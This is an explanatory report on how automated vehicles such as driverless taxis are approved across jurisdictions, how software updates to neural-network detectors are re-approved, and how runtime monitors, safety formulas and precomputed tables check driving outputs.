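The text has needed three rounds of guidance in two years. The third, a report by the Commission's research centre (European Commission, 2025), covers the operational design domain (ODD) and the tests that authorities should carry out themselves.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment, took effect on 24 March 2026. It added provisions for automated valet parking and removed the cap on the number of such vehicles, as Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports. According to the recitals published by Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law, lawmakers first wanted extra safety requirements and test scenarios suited to parking areas and very low speeds. Driverless taxis remain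 subject to the EU's small-series limit, which for passenger cars is 1,500 of each type a year. Such a cap limits the harm from a mistaken approval but also slows the gathering of evidence from the road.

### Britain

Britain will have a national authorisation system in addition to vehicle approval. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises a vehicle for stated locations and circumstances if it can drive itself safely and legally there. The act's safety principles must be designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives. If nobody in the vehicle is in charge of it, as in the taxi, a licensed operator must oversee its journeys.

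Gardner expects Regulation No. 185 to inform the technical requirements for approval, and the act to govern authorisation, licensing and supervision in use. Much of the scheme still needed secondary legislation when he wrote in July 2026, and the government has been aiming for full implementation in the second half of 2027. Until then, it planned to let companies run pilot services under a separate permit for automated passenger services. The taxi company might therefore carry passengers in Britain before the authorisation scheme is complete.

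### California

California comes closest to the staged approval that Danks and London proposed. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026) compared ten US jurisdictions and found California's programme the most elaborate. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. A company that wants to carry passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which has its own sequence of pilot and deployment permits for service with and without drivers.

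Authorisation depends on the operational design domain (ODD) that the company has certified. In its deployment application, the DMV has asked makers to name common conditions, such as snow, in which the vehicle cannot operate reliably. The taxi's ban on driving in snow would therefore begin as the company's statement and become a condition of its permit. Cities have very little say, even though the taxis use their streets.

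California's agencies decide whether a company may operate on public roads and carry passengers. Vehicle design is a federal matter, so the state does not approve it and relies on the maker's own certification that the vehicle meets federal standards.

### China

In China, a maker needs national approval for the vehicle as a product. In December 2025 the industry ministry approved two Level 3 cars for narrow uses, one in congested traffic at up to 50 km/h on specified roads in Chongqing and the other at up to 80 km/h on specified roads in Beijing. Cities regulate driverless services on their streets, and some, such as Shenzhen and Beijing, have passed their own rules on automated vehicles. The taxi company would probably need a new local permit for every city it entered, even if the taxi and its software had not changed.

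A draft national standard in China would make the technical requirements more uniform. China's representative told the UN working group in January 2026 that the country's corresponding regulation builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions. A manufacturer could therefore probably reuse much of its safety case for Regulation No. 185 in China, but would have to meet further requirements.

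### Self-certification in the United States

No federal authority in the United States checks whether an ADS can drive before a company puts it on the road. Makers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, which cover things such as brakes, lights and crash protection, and which regulators wrote with human drivers in mind. A maker whose design does not meet a standard can apply for an exemption, but the usual one covers only 2,500 vehicles a year. Once a system is on the road, NHTSA can require crash reports, investigate defects and seek recalls.

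States therefore decide who may operate. Ahsan and colleagues sort most of them into three groups, based on the rules in January 2026:

- Georgia and North Carolina require registration, insurance and compliance with existing law, with no special programme for automated vehicles.
- Arizona and Washington add a plan for dealing with the police, a self-certification filed with the state, and reporting after deployment.
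- California, Pennsylvania, Texas and the District of Columbia require permission in advance.

Rules differ widely among the states that require permits. Texas introduced its requirement in September 2025 and makes companies fit a recording device, but it does not define an ODD, so the company itself would decide whether to ban the taxi from driving in snow. The District of Columbia still required a safety driver, so the driverless taxi could not operate there. Ahsan and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which more than 93 per cent of the industry's chief executives named a federal framework as the most important step towards safe deployment.

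Federal change has been slow. NHTSA's 2026 notices to adapt the standards for transmission controls and brakes to automated vehicles were still proposals in July, according to *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026). A House bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would require makers to prepare a safety case, but Ahsan and colleagues found no unified federal framework when they submitted their paper in August. NHTSA is also rewriting its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety management systems and safety cases, and will take comments until at least 31 July 2027. The guidance may therefore advise American makers to do much of what Regulation No. 185 would require.

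| Route | What the taxi company would need | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Type approval for its ODD, after an audit, a safety case and tests | Open to objections until 30 January 2027 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Type approval for a predefined area, within the small-series limit | In force, with an amendment from March 2026 |
| Britain's 2024 act | Vehicle approval, authorisation for stated circumstances and a licensed operator | Act passed, full scheme planned for 2027 |
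| California | DMV permits for each stage, and a passenger-service permit | In force |
| China | National product approval and local permits | Approvals under way, national standard in draft |
| US federal law | The maker's own certificate for the vehicle, or an exemption | In force, with changes proposed |

### The dispute over prior approval

The US car industry supports the GTR but opposes copying it unchanged into American law. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the country, took this position in comments to NHTSA on the January draft. It welcomed common international rules, which would help its members sell abroad, and endorsed a vote in favour. It also set out at length the changes the text would need to work in the United States.

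Much of the alliance's criticism concerns vague standards. US law requires federal vehicle standards to be objective and measurable, so that a maker can determine for itself whether it complies. The alliance argues that "competent and careful human driver" provides no baseline and no way to prove equivalence. It makes a similar complaint about "behavioral competency", for which the draft sets no pass or fail grade. The pedestrian example supports its argument, since a maker that certified its own taxi could choose the driver with the slower reactions as the baseline.

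Under type approval, however, the maker would have to defend that choice to an authority before selling the taxi. A broad standard is much less of a problem when someone other than the maker applies it, so the objection counts more against using the phrase in a self-certification system than against using it at all.

The alliance also objects to absolute duties, such as the one in paragraph 4.1.2.1 of the draft GTR, which states that the driving behaviour of an ADS "shall not cause collisions". The alliance points out that sensors can become blocked, other people behave unpredictably and every vehicle needs some distance to stop. If a pedestrian stepped out 10 metres ahead of the taxi at 50 km/h, no braking system could prevent a collision. One could reply that the duty covers only collisions the taxi causes, and that it did not cause this one, but causes are often disputed. If a bus had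 been unloading passengers, for example, a careful driver might have slowed down beforehand.

The alliance would rather prohibit "unreasonable risk", a principle that the GTR also contains. This would allow for collisions that nobody could have avoided, which would answer the objection to absolute duties. But unreasonable risk is hardly more measurable than the comparison with a careful driver, so the objection about vagueness would apply again.

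The duty to obey traffic rules raises a more practical problem, because American traffic laws vary by state and city and often call for judgement. The alliance considers separate software for every jurisdiction unworkable. A driverless taxi already depends on a detailed map of the streets it uses, and that map could include local speed limits and turning bans. Deciding when the taxi may cross a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry is harder, because that may depend on how local police and courts interpret the rule.

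Finally, the alliance complains that the draft regulates companies' internal processes. The rules on simulation, for example, even cover the qualifications of individual staff, and they do not specify how much validation is sufficient. The alliance argues that a well-documented process does not guarantee any particular level of safety, and that outside reviewers would have to make subjective judgements. It doubts that reviewers would always have the skills to judge these systems in complex traffic.

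Although a company can pass a procedural audit and still build a poor taxi, a regulator has little besides procedures to examine before deployment. Fatal crashes are too rare to measure in advance, and makers can prepare for known tests. An auditor could discover in the summer that nobody at the company had investigated the report of missed sleet. Without an audit, NHTSA might not learn of this until a taxi crashed in the winter.

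This dispute is partly about legal form. The alliance accepts that some duties to document and report may belong in regulations separate from the vehicle safety standards. It also suggests that NHTSA could assess vehicles through a voluntary programme, which might later persuade type-approval countries to recognise the results. However, a voluntary programme would probably attract the companies most confident of passing, and the public needs more protection from the others.

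The main argument for prior approval is that, although it can cause delay, it gives an outsider the chance to find a serious fault before anyone is hurt. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* observes that under self-certification, the regulator relies on reports gathered after sale. Pedestrians and passengers may therefore be hurt before the regulator has any reports to read.

An authority still needs to make checks after it grants approval. Japan has long approved vehicle types before sale, yet in 2024 irregularities came to light in its carmakers' certification tests. In response, the transport ministry added sample tests of vehicles from the production line, starting in April 2026.

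## Does the approval still hold when the software changes?

Japan's sample tests can show whether a new car matches the one the ministry approved. But a driverless taxi can change after it leaves the factory, because its maker can send new software to the whole fleet over a mobile network.

An approval applies to a particular version of the software because the evidence for it came from that version. When an engineer rewrites the seat-heater code in a conventional car, a reviewer can usually trace the change and confirm that it doesn't affect the brakes. A neural network stores what it has learnt in millions of numbers called weights. Retraining can alter all of them, so the maker has to test the system again.

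### A detector that improves on average

Suppose the taxi company retrains its pedestrian detector on another year of camera images, mostly taken in daylight. It then runs the approved and retrained versions on the same test recordings and counts how many pedestrians each fails to detect in time.

| Missed pedestrians per 10,000 | Approved version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| In daylight | 20 | 10 |
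| At night | 40 | 80 |
| Overall, if a tenth of encounters are at night | 22 | 17 |
| Overall, if half of encounters are at night | 30 | 45 |

If a tenth of the taxi's encounters with pedestrians happen at night, the retrained detector misses almost a quarter fewer people overall, even though it misses twice as many at night. In a fleet that operates mainly on weekend evenings, the same detector would miss more people overall than the old one.

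The company might not notice the problem if its night recordings contain only 1,000 pedestrians. The approved version would miss about four of them on average and the retrained one about eight, a difference that could easily be chance. With 10,000 pedestrians, the averages would be about 40 and 80, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance.

### Aviation freezes the model

The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) bases its approach on models that finish learning before approval, which lets engineers test the same model that will fly. Its March 2024 concept paper covered models with frozen weights and excluded those that keep learning in service.

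In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). It describes them as a response to the requirements of the EU's AI Act, and wants a framework that could later extend to every area of aviation. The specifications deal with AI assurance, human factors and ethics, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). They cover AI that assists a person (Level 1) and AI that works jointly with one (Level 2), so an aircraft that flew itself unsupervised, as the taxi drives, would probably fall outside them. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation.

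The company may retrain a frozen model on the ground and replace the old version, but the new weights are a change to the approved design. Under the EU's general rules for aircraft, a design change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on airworthiness, and major otherwise. An approved design company can approve its own minor changes, while most major ones go to EASA. In a 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA warned that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates and called for assurance throughout their life cycle. It would therefore be hard to argue that retraining a safety-critical detector is a minor change.

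If the taxi came under these rules, its maker would have to show that the retrained detector worked throughout its operational design domain (ODD). EASA's approach requires an ODD for the learned component as well as for the whole system. If that domain included night driving, the assessor would ask for results at night and, with enough recordings, would see that the misses had doubled. The maker would then have to fix the detector or give up the update.

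In the meantime, the fleet would keep using the approved version, which misses twice as many pedestrians in daylight as the retrained one. The approved version could also become less safe without any change to its software, for example if a city licensed thousands of electric scooters and the detector had been trained on few examples of them.

### Medicine approves a plan for changes

Makers of medical AI face a similar delay. In the United States, a maker must normally go back to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress gave the agency explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. A maker that follows the plan can then make the changes it describes without applying again.

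The FDA's final guidance, from December 2024, divides a plan into three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make, and says whether they will reach every device or only some.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It includes the results that a new version must achieve.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

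The guidance recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify, and the device must keep its intended use. A promise to "improve detection over time" would be too vague.

Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, is an early example. The software coaches a nurse or another operator without specialist training through an ultrasound scan of the heart. The federal rule for this type of device requires a protocol for future changes. The protocol must state how large a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and give the metrics, acceptance criteria and methods for testing any change within its scope. A cardiologist still assesses the images and may notice if an update has made them worse, whereas nobody checks the taxi's view of the road before it drives on.

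A plan for the taxi might allow the company to retrain the detector on new images from the same cameras and mapped streets. The protocol would keep a set of test recordings out of the training data and require the new version to miss no more pedestrians than the approved one in daylight, at night and in rain. The impact assessment would list the risk that training mostly on daytime images could weaken detection at night. The retrained detector would fail this test, and the company could not release it.

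If the protocol had set only an overall target, the same detector would have passed. The regulator would have approved the harmful update months before it existed, and the company could have released it without breaking any rule. Whoever writes the plan must therefore anticipate how retraining could go wrong, which is difficult with a neural network. Separate targets for each condition help, but only for the conditions someone thinks to include. A detector could meet its targets for night and for rain and still miss people with umbrellas on rainy nights.

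The company could try to keep both improvements by using the retrained detector in the day and the approved one after dark. That would be a different change, and switching between the detectors at dusk would carry its own risk. The company would need to apply again unless the plan had listed this change.

### Road rules sort the updates

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, requires vehicle manufacturers to assess whether each software update affects an existing approval. The original text, reproduced in Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, also requires a software update management system, meaning documented procedures for preparing, checking and delivering updates. An authority assesses these procedures and issues a certificate valid for up to three years.

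For every update, the maker must consider whether it changes any parameter on which an approval was based. The maker must also consider whether the update adds, alters or enables a function, whether the approval documents need new entries, and whether the earlier test results still cover the vehicle. It records the answers, the purpose of the update, and whether it asked an authority to approve the update.

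Some rules cover installation. If a remote update fails halfway, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. If updating while the vehicle is moving could be dangerous, the maker must show how it will prevent anyone from driving it until the update is complete. The taxi company would probably install a new detector overnight at the depot.

If an update affects an approval, the maker notifies the authority that granted it. Under UN vehicle regulations, the authority can generally either accept that the modified vehicle still complies or ask for a further test report. It may then extend the approval to the new version or refuse.

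The retrained detector would almost certainly count as part of an approved system, but it is harder to tell whether the old test results still cover the taxi. An engineer who looked at the night-driving figures would have to conclude that they don't. A manager who looked only at the overall figure might decide that the update just improved an approved function, and send it to the fleet without asking. Under the aviation and medical approaches, by contrast, an outsider examines either the new model or the test it must pass.

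### The software identification number

Regulation No. 156 tracks approved software with an identifier called the RXSWIN, where X stands for the number of another UN regulation. An automated lane-keeping system under Regulation No. 157, for example, has an R157SWIN. The European Commission created an equivalent number for fully automated vehicles in its 2022 regulation. An inspector can read the number through the vehicle's standard diagnostic port, or read the software versions there if the vehicle does not store the number.

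The RXSWIN must change only when a modification leads to an extended or new approval. If the taxi company decided that its retrained detector needed neither, two taxis could have the same RXSWIN even though one failed to detect twice as many pedestrians at night as the other. An investigator would therefore also need the exact software version.

According to Glama's copy of the regulation, the maker must keep a register of the software versions associated with each number before and after an update. For each version, the register includes data such as a hash, a short value calculated from a file. Altering the file almost certainly changes its hash, so an investigator could compare hashes to tell which detector a taxi had been running.

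It is less certain whether authorities other than the one that granted the approval should be able to see the register, a question that GlobalAutoRegs includes in its collection. Without access, if a taxi with a Dutch approval hit someone in Lyon, the French authority might have to ask its Dutch counterpart, or the maker, what had changed in its software.

The certificate for update procedures gives authorities some power over a careless manufacturer. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, explains in *Software updates* that it checks continued compliance using information from the manufacturer and can withdraw a certificate early. But vehicle approvals stay valid if the certificate merely expires. Germany has reported a case in which one authority issued the certificate and another the type approval, which caused problems with assessment and enforcement. It proposed that a single authority issue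 both. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain warned in a comment that this would have large consequences for manufacturers that use several authorities.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026) would write software identification numbers and rules for updates into 13 regulations, including those on brakes and steering. It would also let a maker get separate software approvals for new vehicles and those already on the road. The maker could then keep supporting older taxis after fitting better cameras to new ones. The details are still changing. For example, GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27* would drop the requirement that automated lane-keeping systems comply with the newer version of Regulation No. 156.

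### How much change is too much?

Under Regulation No. 185, an update can also undermine the safety case. If the case relied on night-time tests of the old detector, it would no longer support the claim that the taxi can detect pedestrians at night, and the maker would have to revise the case as well as the software.

The experts have not yet agreed how large a change to an automated driving system (ADS) must be before the authority has to review the system again. GlobalAutoRegs reports that they put "system updates and thresholds" on their list of future topics in May 2026, and the item was still on the September list for the second phase of work. Until they agree, authorities may have to judge the first updates to approved systems case by case, and two authorities could treat the same retrained detector differently.

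In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system" under which model updates would not need re-approval. GlobalAutoRegs describes it as organisational processes covering data, model development, validation, change control and monitoring in use. It would operate alongside the existing management systems for safety, cybersecurity and updates.

The Dutch proposal would be quicker than an FDA-style plan because companies would not have to list changes in advance, but it would give the public less protection. An FDA plan commits the maker to particular changes and the results each must achieve. A management system could require the company to validate every model without setting a limit on missed pedestrians at night. The taxi company could then choose the overall average as its measure and release the worse detector.

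The legal standard may not catch the problem either. The 2022 EU regulation defines "unreasonable risk" as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations, so the software is compared with a human driver rather than with its previous version. A taxi that became worse at night could still meet the standard if it remained safer than a manually driven one, and its maker could argue that the word "overall" allows day and night risks to be averaged.

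### Weighing delay against unseen changes

Slow approval can cause harm even when the authority does its job well. Suppose the fleet encounters a million pedestrians a month, a tenth of them at night, and the company develops a detector that halves misses both in daylight and at night. The approved version misses 2,200 people a month and the new one would miss 1,100, so a six-month review would mean 6,600 additional misses. Most would hurt nobody, because the taxi might detect the person a moment later or never cross their path, but some could be fatal. Slow review may also discourage makers from submitting small fixes.

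The detector that gets worse at night is a harder case. For every 10,000 encounters in the fleet that does a tenth of its work after dark, it misses nine fewer people in daylight and four more at night. It does more harm than good only if a miss at night is more than 2.25 times as dangerous as one in daylight. That is plausible, since pedestrians may be less able to judge the taxi's speed in the dark and traffic may move faster on emptier streets, but the company would need evidence. The update also moves risk from people who walk by day to people who walk at night, such as shift workers. An authority could reasonably refuse it for that reason even if total injuries fell.

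Small updates can also add up. If the rules let each new version miss up to 5 per cent more pedestrians at night than the one before, ten updates could raise the number missed by 63 per cent without any of them breaking the limit. A plan should therefore compare every new version with the one the authority originally examined.

For routine retraining, an approved plan is probably the best of these approaches, provided it sets separate targets for conditions such as night and rain. The authority could also keep some test recordings secret. Before release, the new detector could run in the taxis without controlling them while engineers compared its detections with the approved version's. The company could then install it in 20 taxis before the other 980, although 20 taxis may take a long time to encounter enough pedestrians at night to reveal a problem.

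An update that let the taxis drive in snow or above 80 km/h would go beyond what the authority examined, so it should need a new approval however good the company's procedures are. An update that only narrows the limits should not have to wait for approval. If the company discovered a fault in night driving after release, it should be able, within hours, to stop its taxis from driving at night and explain the decision to the authority afterwards.

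## Can each output be approved before it takes effect?

An approved version of the software can still produce a dangerous output. The driverless taxi might pass every test of its pedestrian detector and then plan a path through someone the detector has missed on a wet evening. Output pre-approval could stop that plan before it reached the steering, but only if the check was fast enough and did not repeat the detector's mistake.

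### Decisions a person can approve

Driving software issues commands too often for a person to check them. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated a cruise control that recalculates its command every tenth of a second. At that rate the taxi would issue 36,000 commands an hour. The software would produce 20 more commands in the two seconds an operator might need to approve one.

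Human approval is feasible when the decision can safely wait. For example, a remote operator can confirm a stopped taxi's path around a broken-down lorry. Similarly, software can propose the beam angles and doses for a course of radiotherapy, and a doctor can study the plan before the first session and reject it if necessary.

An operator who approves a self-driving taxi's plan to drive round a lorry does not approve every command that follows from it. The manoeuvre might take 15 seconds and 150 commands. If a cyclist appears after the operator has approved the plan, the taxi has to stop without waiting for further approval. Operators may also become less attentive after confirming hundreds of sound proposals, so the company would need to test occasionally whether they still reject a bad one.

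### A complex controller, a monitor and a simple fallback

Faster decisions need a runtime monitor, such as the harness in Malta's scheme. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, pioneered by the computer scientist Lui Sha. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). Sha also co-wrote an extension of it, *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026).

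The architecture has a complex controller, which in the taxi is the AI, a runtime monitor and a fallback controller simple enough for engineers to verify. They work in a repeating cycle:

1. The complex controller proposes an output, such as a speed for the next tenth of a second.
2. The monitor predicts where that output would leave the vehicle.
3. The monitor checks whether the fallback could still keep the vehicle safe from there.
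4. If it could, the output takes effect. If not, the monitor discards the output and the fallback takes control.

*Certified Control* (2021) calls the states from which the fallback can always recover the "recovery region". Suppose the taxi is approaching a parked lorry at 10 metres per second and its fallback can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The taxi needs 10 metres to stop and covers one metre in each cycle. At 12 metres from the lorry, the monitor accepts a command to hold that speed, because the taxi will have 11 metres left. At 10 metres it rejects the same command, and the fallback stops the taxi just as it reaches the lorry. A real monitor would add a margin for brake delay and errors in the measured distance.

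*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this arrangement as separating the AI's capability from its authority. Even if the AI is by far the best driver in the taxi, its commands reach the wheels only when the monitor allows them. The Boeing 777 uses a related design. According to *Certified Control*, it has a sophisticated main controller and a secondary one, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the simpler design's limits.

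Aviation engineers call the general approach run-time assurance. The standards body ASTM International published a standard for it, F3269, in 2017. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) cites both the first edition and the 2021 edition, and their titles show that the scope grew from unmanned aircraft to aircraft systems in general.

This design is attractive for approval because the examiner can concentrate on a small program. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) explains that the monitor, the switch and the fallback need a higher level of assurance than the complex function, and that the monitor needs inputs it can trust. If the taxi's monitor took its list of nearby objects from the AI's own detector, engineers would have to assure that detector to the same high level, and the examiner could no longer concentrate on a small program. The monitor itself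 can also become too complicated. A few lines of code can compare a planned speed with 80 km/h, but a program that recognises snow in camera images may be as hard to verify as the AI it checks.

### Advice computed in advance

Aircraft collision avoidance shows how outputs can be examined years before anyone uses them. TCAS, the system on today's airliners, warns pilots when another aircraft comes too close and recommends a manoeuvre (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026). Its successor, ACAS X, developed under the US Federal Aviation Administration, looks up its advice in tables that a computer filled in beforehand.

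To build a table, engineers divide possible encounters into a grid. Each point on the grid combines values such as the difference in altitude, both aircraft's vertical speeds, the time until they pass each other and the advice already given. They assign a very large penalty to a near-collision and small penalties to an unnecessary alert or a reversal of earlier advice. A computer then works backwards from the moment the aircraft pass to calculate the expected penalty for every possible advisory at every point.

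In flight, the program estimates the current situation, looks up the nearest entries and issues the advisory with the lowest cost. If another aircraft is 200 feet above and 20 seconds away, the table might give a cost of 60 for "climb", 25 for no alert and 8 for "descend", so the pilots would hear an instruction to descend.

Because the tables do not change in flight, examiners can run millions of simulated encounters through them before approval. They can also compare individual entries with mathematical proofs of which manoeuvres are safe. One comparison, of an early version of ACAS X, found entries that conflicted with the proofs. These checks cover the advice in the tables but not the measurements used to look it up, so if the other aircraft reports the wrong altitude, the program will look up the wrong entry.

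A driverless taxi could not look up everything it does in a table. Five variables with 20 values each need 3.2 million entries, which is easy to store. But a street with ten road users, each described by a position and velocity in two dimensions, needs 40 variables, and the table would have about 10^52 entries. Researchers have compressed ACAS X tables for drones into neural networks, but those networks must then be checked. Bansal and colleagues observe that formally verifying neural networks still takes a lot of computation and does not scale to the large networks that drive cars.

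### A formula for the following distance

A formula can replace a table when a danger is simple enough. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, proposed a set of such formulas called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They wanted to turn the legal duty to take reasonable care into rules a computer can check. The rules cover rear-end collisions, reckless cutting in, right of way and limited visibility.

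For a taxi behind another car, the minimum safe gap is

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / (2b) − w² / (2B),

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols mean:

- d is the gap in metres between the front of the taxi and the back of the car ahead.
- v is the taxi's speed and w is the speed of the car ahead, in metres per second.
- t is the taxi's response time in seconds, before it starts to brake.
- a is the most the taxi might accelerate during that time, in metres per second squared.
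- b is the least braking the taxi will then apply, in the same unit.
- B is the hardest braking expected from the car ahead, also in that unit.

The first three terms add up to the distance the taxi needs to stop if it is still accelerating when the car ahead brakes. The last term is the distance the car ahead covers before it stops.

Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. The response time is 0.5 seconds. The taxi may accelerate at 3 metres per second squared and will brake at 4, and the car ahead may brake at 8. During the response time the taxi travels 10.4 metres and reaches 21.5 metres per second. It then needs 57.8 metres to stop, while the car ahead needs 25. The minimum gap is therefore 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres.

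If the actual gap is 45 metres, a monitor using this rule accepts a plan to stay at 20 metres per second but rejects a plan to travel at 22, because the higher speed raises the minimum gap to about 55 metres. The rejected speed is about 79 km/h, which is within the taxi's approved limit of 80 km/h, so a check of the speed limit alone would have accepted the plan.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which starts at a safe gap, and brakes as the rule requires whenever the gap becomes too short, will never hit the car ahead. The proof assumes that the other car neither reverses nor brakes harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal proofs for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other. The monitor can apply the rules to each nearby car separately and enforce the strictest result, which keeps the calculation quick.

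Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the numbers, which would give regulators real influence over individual outputs. By setting B at 8, a regulator would approve in advance every following distance that is safe on that assumption.

BMW uses a comparable check in a Level 3 car that regulators have approved for motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes a simplified version. Camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, have separate channels, and each channel checks whether an object has come within a safety distance that depends on the car's speed. If at least two channels detect a violation and the main planner has not responded enough, the car makes an emergency stop. A single faulty sensor therefore cannot prevent an emergency stop or cause one. BMW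 also treats needless hard braking as a hazard and sets a separate safety requirement for it.

### Outputs that carry a proof

These monitors have to work out whether an output is safe. The AI could instead supply a proof of safety with each output, so that the monitor only has to check the proof. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For example, a powerful computer may be unable to factor a very large number, but it can check proposed factors almost instantly by multiplying them.

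*Certified Control* applies this idea to vehicles. The main controller gathers evidence that its planned action is safe, and a small monitor checks it. To show that the lane is clear, for example, the controller might select laser scanner readings from the road surface ahead. The monitor would then check that the readings reach far enough for the vehicle to stop and are too close together for a car to fit between them. It would also need to confirm that the readings came from the scanner unaltered.

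*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) gives a more general definition. A guaranteed safe system has a world model of how its surroundings can behave, a safety specification of what must not happen, and a verifier. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof or something weaker, such as a probability bound.

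The world model is the difficult part for driving. It should cover every effect relevant to safety and be cautious where feasible. If it assumes that pedestrians move at no more than 2 metres per second, the proof does not cover someone running for a bus. If it allows for every pedestrian to sprint into the road at any moment, the taxi may never have a provably safe way past a crowded pavement.

Results so far cover parts of the problem. Bansal and colleagues use a laser-based detector that is guaranteed to find any obstacle above a minimum height, which rises with distance. From this they calculate a maximum speed at which the vehicle can always stop in time. The guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stay still or move away, so it does not cover a pedestrian who steps off the kerb.

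*Containment Verification* (2026) offers machine-checked proofs of a different kind, about the software boundary that an AI's actions must pass through. The proofs hold whatever action the AI model selects, so they don't require trust in the model or its training. They do assume that every real-world effect passes through that boundary. For the taxi, a similar proof could establish that no command above 80 km/h reaches the motor, but not that the road ahead is empty.

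### Checking the approved limits

A collision check does not keep the taxi within its approved scope, because a turn into an unmapped street may be safe for the next ten seconds. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave a simulated car faulty instructions, such as skipping a checkpoint or entering a restricted area. Monitors that checked only for physical danger detected none of these faults. A monitor that also predicted the effect on the rest of the journey raised the rate of successful missions from 0.44 to 0.73 and took 0.08 milliseconds per check, but it detected only 59 per cent of the faults.

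Such a monitor suits the taxi's map and speed limit. Weather is harder to specify, partly because conditions interact. Light rain or darkness alone may be harmless, but together they can hide a pedestrian in a dark coat. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, argue that experts often cannot specify these interactions beforehand, so their descriptions of the operational design domain (ODD) are incomplete.

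Christensen and colleagues build the ODD from recorded conditions instead. Every recorded point inside the ODD gives nearby conditions a score between 0 and 1, which falls with distance. The individual scores combine into

score = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃)…

and the system counts as inside its ODD if the result reaches a threshold. For example, suppose the threshold is 0.7 and only two recorded points are close enough to matter. If they give the taxi's current conditions scores of 0.6 and 0.5, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8, and the taxi is inside. If the scores are 0.2 and 0.1, the total is 0.28 and it is outside. Developers set the threshold with separate data, based on how often they will accept a false exclusion. Conditions they have labelled as outside must score well below it.

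This could warn the taxi of unfamiliar combinations that no expert had listed. But the score depends on the accuracy of the taxi's measurements and the company's labels. If the taxi once drove through sleet without incident and someone labelled the trip as normal, the ODD would grow to include sleet. The authority should therefore treat the calculated ODD as an extra warning and keep the limits it has approved.

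### Shared errors and wrong assumptions

Separate sensors make a monitor less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes, but how much less likely is hard to estimate. In an illustration by Werling and colleagues, three sensors encounter the same 1,000 pedestrians and miss none, one and two of them respectively. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss a given pedestrian is about 1.1 in 100,000. But if heavy spray blinds both the camera and the lidar in one encounter in 10,000, that alone adds 10 misses per 100,000 encounters, roughly nine times the original estimate.

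*AutoAgent0* (2026) measured how much perception matters. Its developers added a rule-based check to an existing driving model, without retraining it, and tested the combination on difficult simulated routes. They then added better detection of the surroundings, and finally a planner that could steer round an obstacle or reverse when the check had rejected every normal plan.

| Version | Collisions per route | Successful routes |
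|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 0.445 | 63.4% |
| With the rule-based check | 0.095 | 60.0% |
| With the check and better detection | 0.050 | 74.0% |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 0.145 | 83.4% |
| The same, with the simulator's own data on the surroundings | 0.110 | 90.3% |

The check prevented most collisions, but slightly fewer routes succeeded because the car often had no alternative to a rejected plan. Better detection improved both figures, and perfect information brought a further gain. *AutoAgent0* identifies perception as the main remaining bottleneck. The recovery manoeuvres got more cars to their destinations but nearly tripled the collisions, since moving past an obstacle is riskier than stopping behind it. They also rely on a vision-language model, which interprets images and text and takes seconds to choose a manoeuvre. That is quick enough for a stopped taxi but,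 like the remote operator, too slow for an emergency check.

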